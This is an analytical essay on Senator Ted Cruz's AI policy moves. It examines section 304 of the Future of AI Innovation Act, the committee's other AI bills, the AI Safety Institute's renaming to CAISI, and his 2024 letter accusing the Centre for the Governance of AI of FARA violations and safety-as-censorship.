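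Cruz could answer that efforts to prevent disparate impact sometimes discriminate in another way. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven, Connecticut, broke the law by throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had outscored minority candidates. A developer who adjusts a model until every group gets similar results could face the same problem. That is a good reason to restrict some remedies but a weaker reason to discourage measurement, since an assessment only shows whether the results are unequal.

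The item on agency reviews has the strongest case. Few people would want officials to check training data for opinions the government dislikes, and Cruz had raised this concern in his 2023 letter to the FTC. But the clause was loosely drafted. It joins reviews for bias or misinformation to reviews for contrary positions with "and", so an agency might have argued that it could still check for bias alone.

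Section 304 applied to federal agencies and placed no limits on what AI models could produce. Companies could still have tested their products for bias, and states could have required them to. The section did not define "Federal agency", so it was unclear whether independent regulators, including the FTC and some financial regulators, would have had to comply.

IT Brew (2024) reported that critics thought the amendment was meant to undo protections in Biden's order. That is a fair reading of the items on disparate impact, which conflicted with the order's provisions on federal AI systems, hiring and housing. The committee refused to repeal the order but approved a clause that would have reversed much of what it did about discrimination.

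Democrats had the votes to stop section 304 if they stayed united, as they had apparently done on repeal. The committee then passed the amended bill by voice vote, so there is no record of who supported it. In the committee's announcement, Cantwell praised the bill's voluntary guidelines and testing programs, but neither her statement nor the list of main provisions mentioned section 304. Democrats may have accepted the section to keep the bill moving and hoped to remove it later, but that is a guess.

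### Section 305

Accounts differ on how many of Cruz's amendments passed. MeriTalk reported that at least one did and described the provision that became section 304. The AI newsletter Transformer reported that "several" passed, while Axios mentioned several that failed and none that passed. The bill text reported by the committee does not show who wrote each clause, so only section 304 can be clearly attributed to Cruz.

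Section 305 is the most likely candidate for the second. It dealt with "temporary fellows", defined as fellows, contractors, consultants and others who work for an agency but are not federal employees. Before a temporary fellow worked on AI under the bill, the fellow and the agency head would have had to certify that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions", meaning work that only officials should do. Inspectors general would have audited the use of fellows every year and reported who was paying them.

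The section closely matches Cruz's complaint that AI companies place their people in government to write the rules, but it would not have covered his main examples. It excluded the industry-funded fellows in Senate offices, because Congress is not an agency. It also excluded former company employees whom the government had hired, such as Paul Christiano. The section would have helped someone in Cruz's position by requiring agencies to send the certifications and audit reports to ranking members as well as chairs.

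### The other AI bills

According to its record of the meeting, the committee approved ten AI bills. Most passed by voice vote, some in a block with bills on landslides and hotel fees. The exception was the CREATE AI Act, which passed 19–7. It would have established a national computing resource for AI researchers who can't afford their own.

Several of the other bills would give NIST more work. Under the VET AI Act, it would write guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems, and under the TEST AI Act, it would expand its test facilities. Cantwell and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, sponsored a bill for AI scholarships and another for training small businesses. The committee also considered a bill for a public awareness campaign and Cruz's own TAKE IT DOWN Act. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, withdrew a bill to study AI's energy use because it lacked support.

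In his opening statement, Cruz praised a bill by Blackburn and Mark Warner to help Americans take part in setting international standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, he called it "sensible" because he thought China was using standards organizations to get ahead. He contrasted his own bill with "many of the other AI-related bills" on the agenda, which he thought did not address real problems.

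Cruz's warning about European-style regulation fits another of these bills, Republican John Thune's AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, better than it fits the institute bill. As introduced in 2023, Thune's bill would have required companies with the highest-risk systems to certify that they met federal standards, with civil penalties for violations. The institute bill contained no comparable duty for companies. *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), released by Thune's office after the vote, quoted him in favor of "basic rules of the road" that would protect consumers and limit government intervention.

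### What happened to the bill and the institute

The committee voted just before the August recess in an election year. Two weeks later, the law firm Mintz wrote in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) that the bills were unlikely to pass before the session ended unless leaders attached them to must-pass legislation. Cantwell formally reported the institute bill to the Senate on December 18, 2024. It died without a vote in the full Senate when the session ended about two weeks later.

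In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and criticized the use of national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Despite predictions in early 2025 that the institute was finished, the center kept much of the institute's work, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also took on new jobs, such as evaluating foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

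Trump achieved part of section 304's aim without Congress. In April 2025 he told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. On July 23 he signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It lists critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism among objectionable ideas in AI models.

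The 2025 order resembles section 304 in its politics but works differently. Section 304 would have limited what agencies could encourage, while the order uses federal contracts to influence how companies build the models they sell to the government. Officials must therefore decide whether a model is neutral, which is close to what Cruz had wanted to prevent when he tried to stop agencies from judging training data by their own view of bias. Companies can still sell other models to other customers, and a buyer may reasonably set conditions for what it buys.

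Senators reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. By then Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee and could decide whether the bill came up for a vote. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which includes funding for the renamed center, CAISI. Members added work on standards for AI agents and told CAISI to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research autonomously. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed raising the center's authorized funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment. The committee also approved the CREATE AI Act 29–0.

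## The November 2024 letter on foreign influence and AI censorship

On November 21, 2024, sixteen days after Republicans won the Senate, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit research institute. He accused GovAI of trying to influence American AI policy without registering under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. He also argued that European ideas about AI safety would bring censorship to the United States (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

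### The conference and the charge

GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute opened a two-day conference in San Francisco on the day Cruz signed the letter. The institute planned for about 100 invited guests to discuss "frontier AI safety frameworks", which are AI companies' own policies for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. At a summit in Seoul that May, leading developers had promised to write these frameworks. The UK government presented the conference as a forum for exchanging ideas on how to keep those promises.

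Cruz was wrong to call the UK AI Safety Institute Britain's "AI regulator" and to say the guests would discuss "a new global regulatory framework". The institute tests models and does research but has no regulatory powers, and the frameworks were voluntary.

His evidence against GovAI went beyond the conference. GovAI had sent comments to federal agencies, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and met policymakers in Washington. It belonged to the consortium that advised the American AI Safety Institute, and NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models cited its work several times.

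Cruz asked the department for three things by December 12: documents showing when GovAI had registered, its communications with GovAI about FARA since January 2023, and any communications with GovAI or other "foreign counterparts" under Justice AI, a departmental initiative on AI. In the letter, he said these would assist "my investigation" but did not ask the department to open one. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, said he had requested a Justice Department investigation.

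### Principal and agent

Cruz had good reason to call GovAI's work political. FARA's definition of political activity covers anything meant to influence American officials, or any section of the public, on US policy, which plainly includes comments to federal agencies. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), which Cruz cited, also records that its director, Ben Garfinkel, and its head of policy, Markus Anderljung, met policymakers in Washington.

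Some of Cruz's other examples are weaker. The speaker at the Senate forum was Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who led GovAI's work on economics, and he spoke about the labor market. Republican Senators Rounds and Young had helped organize the forums. The citations in NIST's draft show that the agency found GovAI's research useful, but not that GovAI shaped the guidance.

But political activity requires registration only when someone does it as the agent of a foreign principal, and the duty to register falls on the agent. Cruz wrote that GovAI "qualifies as a 'principal of a foreign agent'" and concluded that GovAI should register, but being a principal doesn't create that duty. GovAI's British company is a foreign principal, as is any organization formed abroad, but Cruz still had to say who was acting for it.

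Foreign money can be evidence that someone is an agent, but it does not automatically make them one. Cruz's quotation from the statute obscures this. In his version, an organization must register if a foreign principal finances its activities "in whole or in major part". The full sentence, which the Justice Department (2023) quotes in an advisory opinion, uses those words to describe a person from whom the agent takes orders. The clause is meant to cover agents who work for a foreign principal through a middleman.

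The law firm Wiley read the letter more charitably in its alert, *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024). It took Cruz to mean that foreigners controlled GovAI's American branch, which would make the branch their agent. Cruz had called the branch a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office and said that most of GovAI's officers and directors were foreign citizens.

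Cruz seems to have had GovAI's corporate structure backwards. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the American entity, a tax-exempt charity, controls the British company. Cruz took his information about directors from the British companies register, which covers only the subsidiary. He was right that Garfinkel lived in Britain and that GovAI did most of its work there, so the American parent may have done little on its own. But the meetings and the Senate appearance in 2023 took place before GovAI had its own company in either country. Until 2024, its fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, handled its legal and financial affairs.

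A better argument would have focused on individual staff, because FARA's definition of an agent includes an employee of a foreign principal. *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits*, a digest by ICNL, a group that studies non-profit law, describes a helpful precedent from January 2022, when the Justice Department told a foreign university's vice president for government relations to register even though the university received no money from its government. An employee of GovAI's British company who came to Washington to discuss AI policy might be in a similar position, but lobbying the US government was the vice president's job and only a small part of Garfinkel's.

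### Did the British government direct GovAI?

The letter's main charge was foreign influence, which in its most serious form would mean acting on behalf of the British government. As evidence, Cruz cited the jointly run conference and some "research collaborations" with the UK AI Safety Institute, but he produced no contract, payment or instruction.

GovAI's money came mainly from private donors. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, which expected to cover most of GovAI's costs for two years from 2024. Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended a further $400,000 in the month of Cruz's letter. GovAI named no government among its large donors for 2023 and 2024, though some donors were anonymous. GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023 and about $6.1 million in 2024.

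Cruz did not use some better evidence of GovAI's closeness to the British government. GovAI had given British policymakers "extensive advice" and lent staff to the government's technology department and, in 2024, to the UK AI Safety Institute. The Justice Department has sometimes taken a broad view of which such arrangements require registration. ICNL reports that in December 2023 the department told an American non-profit working on atrocity crimes that it would have to register because it had agreed to train a foreign government's officials and give them information. That government would not have paid the non-profit or controlled what it told American agencies.

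An opinion from October 2024 concerns a situation even more like the San Francisco conference. An American non-profit planned to run a conference abroad with a foreign research institute, and the department told it to register because its agreement with the institute required it to pay American policymakers' travel costs. If GovAI had taken on similar duties for the British government, Cruz might have had a valid argument.

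But these opinions apply only to the facts in each request. The Justice Department's general guidance, *The Scope of Agency Under FARA*, is narrower. It says that the principal must have some power over the agent, or the agent some sense of obligation to the principal. Agreeing with a foreign government is not enough. Most of GovAI's known help went to Britain, and nothing in the letter shows that Britain told GovAI what to say in Washington.

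### The academic exemption

FARA exempts people engaged only in "bona fide religious, scholastic, academic, or scientific pursuits". Cruz argued in a footnote that GovAI did not qualify for this exemption because it also advocated policies. He cited a June 2023 advisory opinion in which the Justice Department refused the exemption to a language-teaching non-profit because some of its planned work was political.

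He was probably right under the department's reading of the law. The department's regulations deny the exemption to anyone engaged in political activities for a foreign principal, and the law firm Covington's guide, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (“FARA”)* (2026), warns that this excludes much of what think tanks do. But the lawyer Pavla Ovtchinnikova and a co-author point out that the restriction is not in the statute. They think the exemption makes more sense if it covers political work done for academic purposes, since people who do no political or other registrable work don't need it. Courts have barely considered FARA's exemptions, so the question remains open.

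Cruz's case lacked the kind of contract described in the opinion he cited. There, a language school was to sign a contract with a foreign association funded by a foreign government, and the contract itself required the political content.

Cruz said that no other exemption applied but did not discuss any of them. The obvious candidate covers activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". In March 2024 the department used it to exempt an American non-profit that had a grant from a foreign non-profit, because the work served the American group's own aims and the donor had little influence over it. GovAI's American charity could have made a similar argument, provided that no foreign government directed the work or would directly benefit from it.

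Covington says that FARA, read literally, is broad enough to cover routine work by universities and charities, yet it had only about 550 registrants in early 2026. Cruz was entitled to ask whether GovAI should register, but his letter declared that it should, without identifying an agent.

### The reply

Cruz made the letter public on December 2. GovAI told Reuters that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence*. FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* reported that the Justice Department did not immediately answer questions from the press. No reply to Cruz or action against GovAI has become public.

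The change of government did not help Cruz's complaint, even though he now chaired the committee. Covington reports that in early 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct resembling traditional espionage and told the Justice Department's FARA office to focus on civil enforcement and guidance. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* announced plans for a larger presence in Washington in 2026.

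### Safety as censorship

The rest of the letter concerns speech. Cruz wrote that some academics and "technocrats" define AI's safety risks as "disinformation," "bias and underrepresentation," and "risks to the environment". He argued that they wanted enforceable standards, which would let officials control AI developers and "censor disfavored code and AI-generated material".

Cruz took his list of three subjects from the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and Britain supported. The report also covers cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. Leaving these out makes safety look like a euphemism for controlling speech. The report summarizes research and does not recommend specific policies.

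Cruz then claimed that Biden's executive order set out a plan to "determine what content Americans can see and share". The order granted no such power. Its section on synthetic content mainly called for guidance, including on how to stop AI from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. Cruz's own TAKE IT DOWN Act also targets such intimate images.

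The order did call for recommendations on how to test federal agencies' generative AI for "misleading" and "inflammatory" outputs. The letter does not mention this provision, which is closer to what worried Cruz because officials would have to decide what counts as misleading.

His complaint about NIST's Generative AI Profile, the voluntary guidance he had already criticized in July, has more substance. Several of the twelve risks the guide covers have little to do with opinion, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, weak computer security and leaks of private data. Others include hateful content, harmful bias and "information integrity", which covers misinformation. In a later letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) released, Cruz quoted the guide's concern about "offensive or hateful language" and "stereotypical content". American law protects most such speech, so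 a federal agency was advising companies to reduce some lawful speech.

Advice is not censorship if companies can ignore it, but they can't always. Cruz noted in the later letter that federal purchasing guidance and several state AI bills had relied on NIST's risk framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, offered companies a legal defense that depended partly on following the framework. A narrower rule letting agencies and states use NIST's security tests but not its advice on lawful speech would have met his objection.

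The letter's account of past censorship is less careful. Cruz said that a federal cybersecurity agency had used worries about misinformation to justify censoring Americans during the 2020 election and the pandemic. Officials did contact platforms about posts, and whether this amounted to coercion is a fair question. The Supreme Court dismissed a major lawsuit on the subject in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide that question. Cruz introduced his conclusion with "as we now know", followed by a quotation about politicians' motives taken from a post by Elon Musk.

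Cruz's European example also involved Musk's company X. He wrote that the EU had gone after X for "not censoring" supposed misinformation. The article he cited reported preliminary findings from July 2024, which concerned misleading account verification, an inadequate advertising database and poor access to data for researchers. The EU brought the case under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, not the AI Act. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over those three issues.

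Cruz could have cited better evidence. A separate part of the same investigation examined how X handled illegal content and disinformation. In August 2024, Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, publicly warned Musk about harmful content shortly before Musk interviewed Trump on X. The European Commission said Breton had not cleared the warning with his colleagues.

The text of the AI Act also partly supports Cruz. He quoted a passage from its preamble that lists "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the possible systemic risks of powerful models. The preamble helps in interpreting the law but imposes no duties. However, the Act does require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a regulator could have used the preamble to demand action against false content.

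The EU's 2025 code of practice for these developers was narrower. It requires them all to examine the risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anderljung of GovAI was one of the vice-chairs who drafted it. Harmful manipulation could still involve speech, but the list looks little like the "left-wing social policy" that Cruz thought GovAI was promoting. One of GovAI's submissions to the White House had proposed testing advanced models for potential misuse by autocrats.

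### The British agreement and the European treaty

Cruz also objected that the Biden administration was working with Britain and the EU on AI without explicit direction from Congress. His first example was the April 2024 agreement between the American and British safety institutes. The institutes planned to run at least one joint test of a publicly available model and possibly exchange staff.

Congress had given some direction in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which told the government to support cooperation with allies on assessing trustworthy AI. Two days before Cruz's letter, the institutes published their joint tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered its biological, cyber and software-development abilities and the strength of its safeguards, but not its political opinions.

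His complaint that Congress had not received the agreement is more reasonable. Since 2023 the law has required the executive branch to send Congress non-binding agreements that could significantly affect foreign policy. Whether a plan for joint testing meets that threshold is debatable, but there was little reason to keep the text from the committee that oversees NIST.

Speech was a more natural concern at the wider government meeting that ended in San Francisco as GovAI's conference began. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the risks of AI-generated content were already a main topic there. The nine national governments and the EU did not need GovAI to put speech on the agenda.

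The second agreement was the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human rights organization of 46 countries, is separate from the EU. Cruz wrote that the administration had "entered into" the treaty with the EU and ten other non-member states. The United States had signed the treaty, but signing did not make it binding. Cruz's count appears to describe the countries outside the Council that negotiated the text, not all of which had signed it.

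Cruz was right that Biden had not sent the convention to the Senate, and Biden left office without doing so. But Cruz wrote only eleven weeks after the signing, and presidents often wait years to submit treaties. The convention deals mainly with governments' use of AI and lets each country choose how to address private companies, so ratifying it would not have brought the EU AI Act into US law.

### Later letters

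As chairman, Cruz used a similar approach against an American group. In October 2024 he published a report attacking the National Science Foundation's spending on diversity. On April 7, 2025 he connected that complaint to AI in a letter to the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank with grants from the foundation and the Energy Department. He wrote that the Biden administration's real aim in AI safety had been to create a framework for "policing speech", and he demanded the group's documents about the AI Safety Institute.

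Congress has a stronger claim to answers from a group that spends federal money. Cruz's case was also strengthened when, after Trump ordered agencies to end "equity-related" grants, the group retitled its old announcement of the awards and removed the references to Biden's order and to equity. But one of the grants paid for a research network on sharing data while protecting privacy, which is an unlikely tool for policing speech.

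Other Republicans invoked FARA in 2026, with China as the suspected foreign principal. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas asked the Justice Department in June to investigate groups campaigning against data centers, according to Nomani (2026). Six House members sent a broader request on July 21 (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). Both requests relied on research by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, about Chinese state media and about non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai.

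The House letter does not mention GovAI. It names a foreign government and a suspected source of money, which Cruz had not done, and it asks whether groups should register instead of declaring that they must. The central difficulty is the same. Many Americans oppose data centers over electricity bills and water use, so an investigator would have to show that a particular group acted for Beijing, not just that its campaign suited Beijing.
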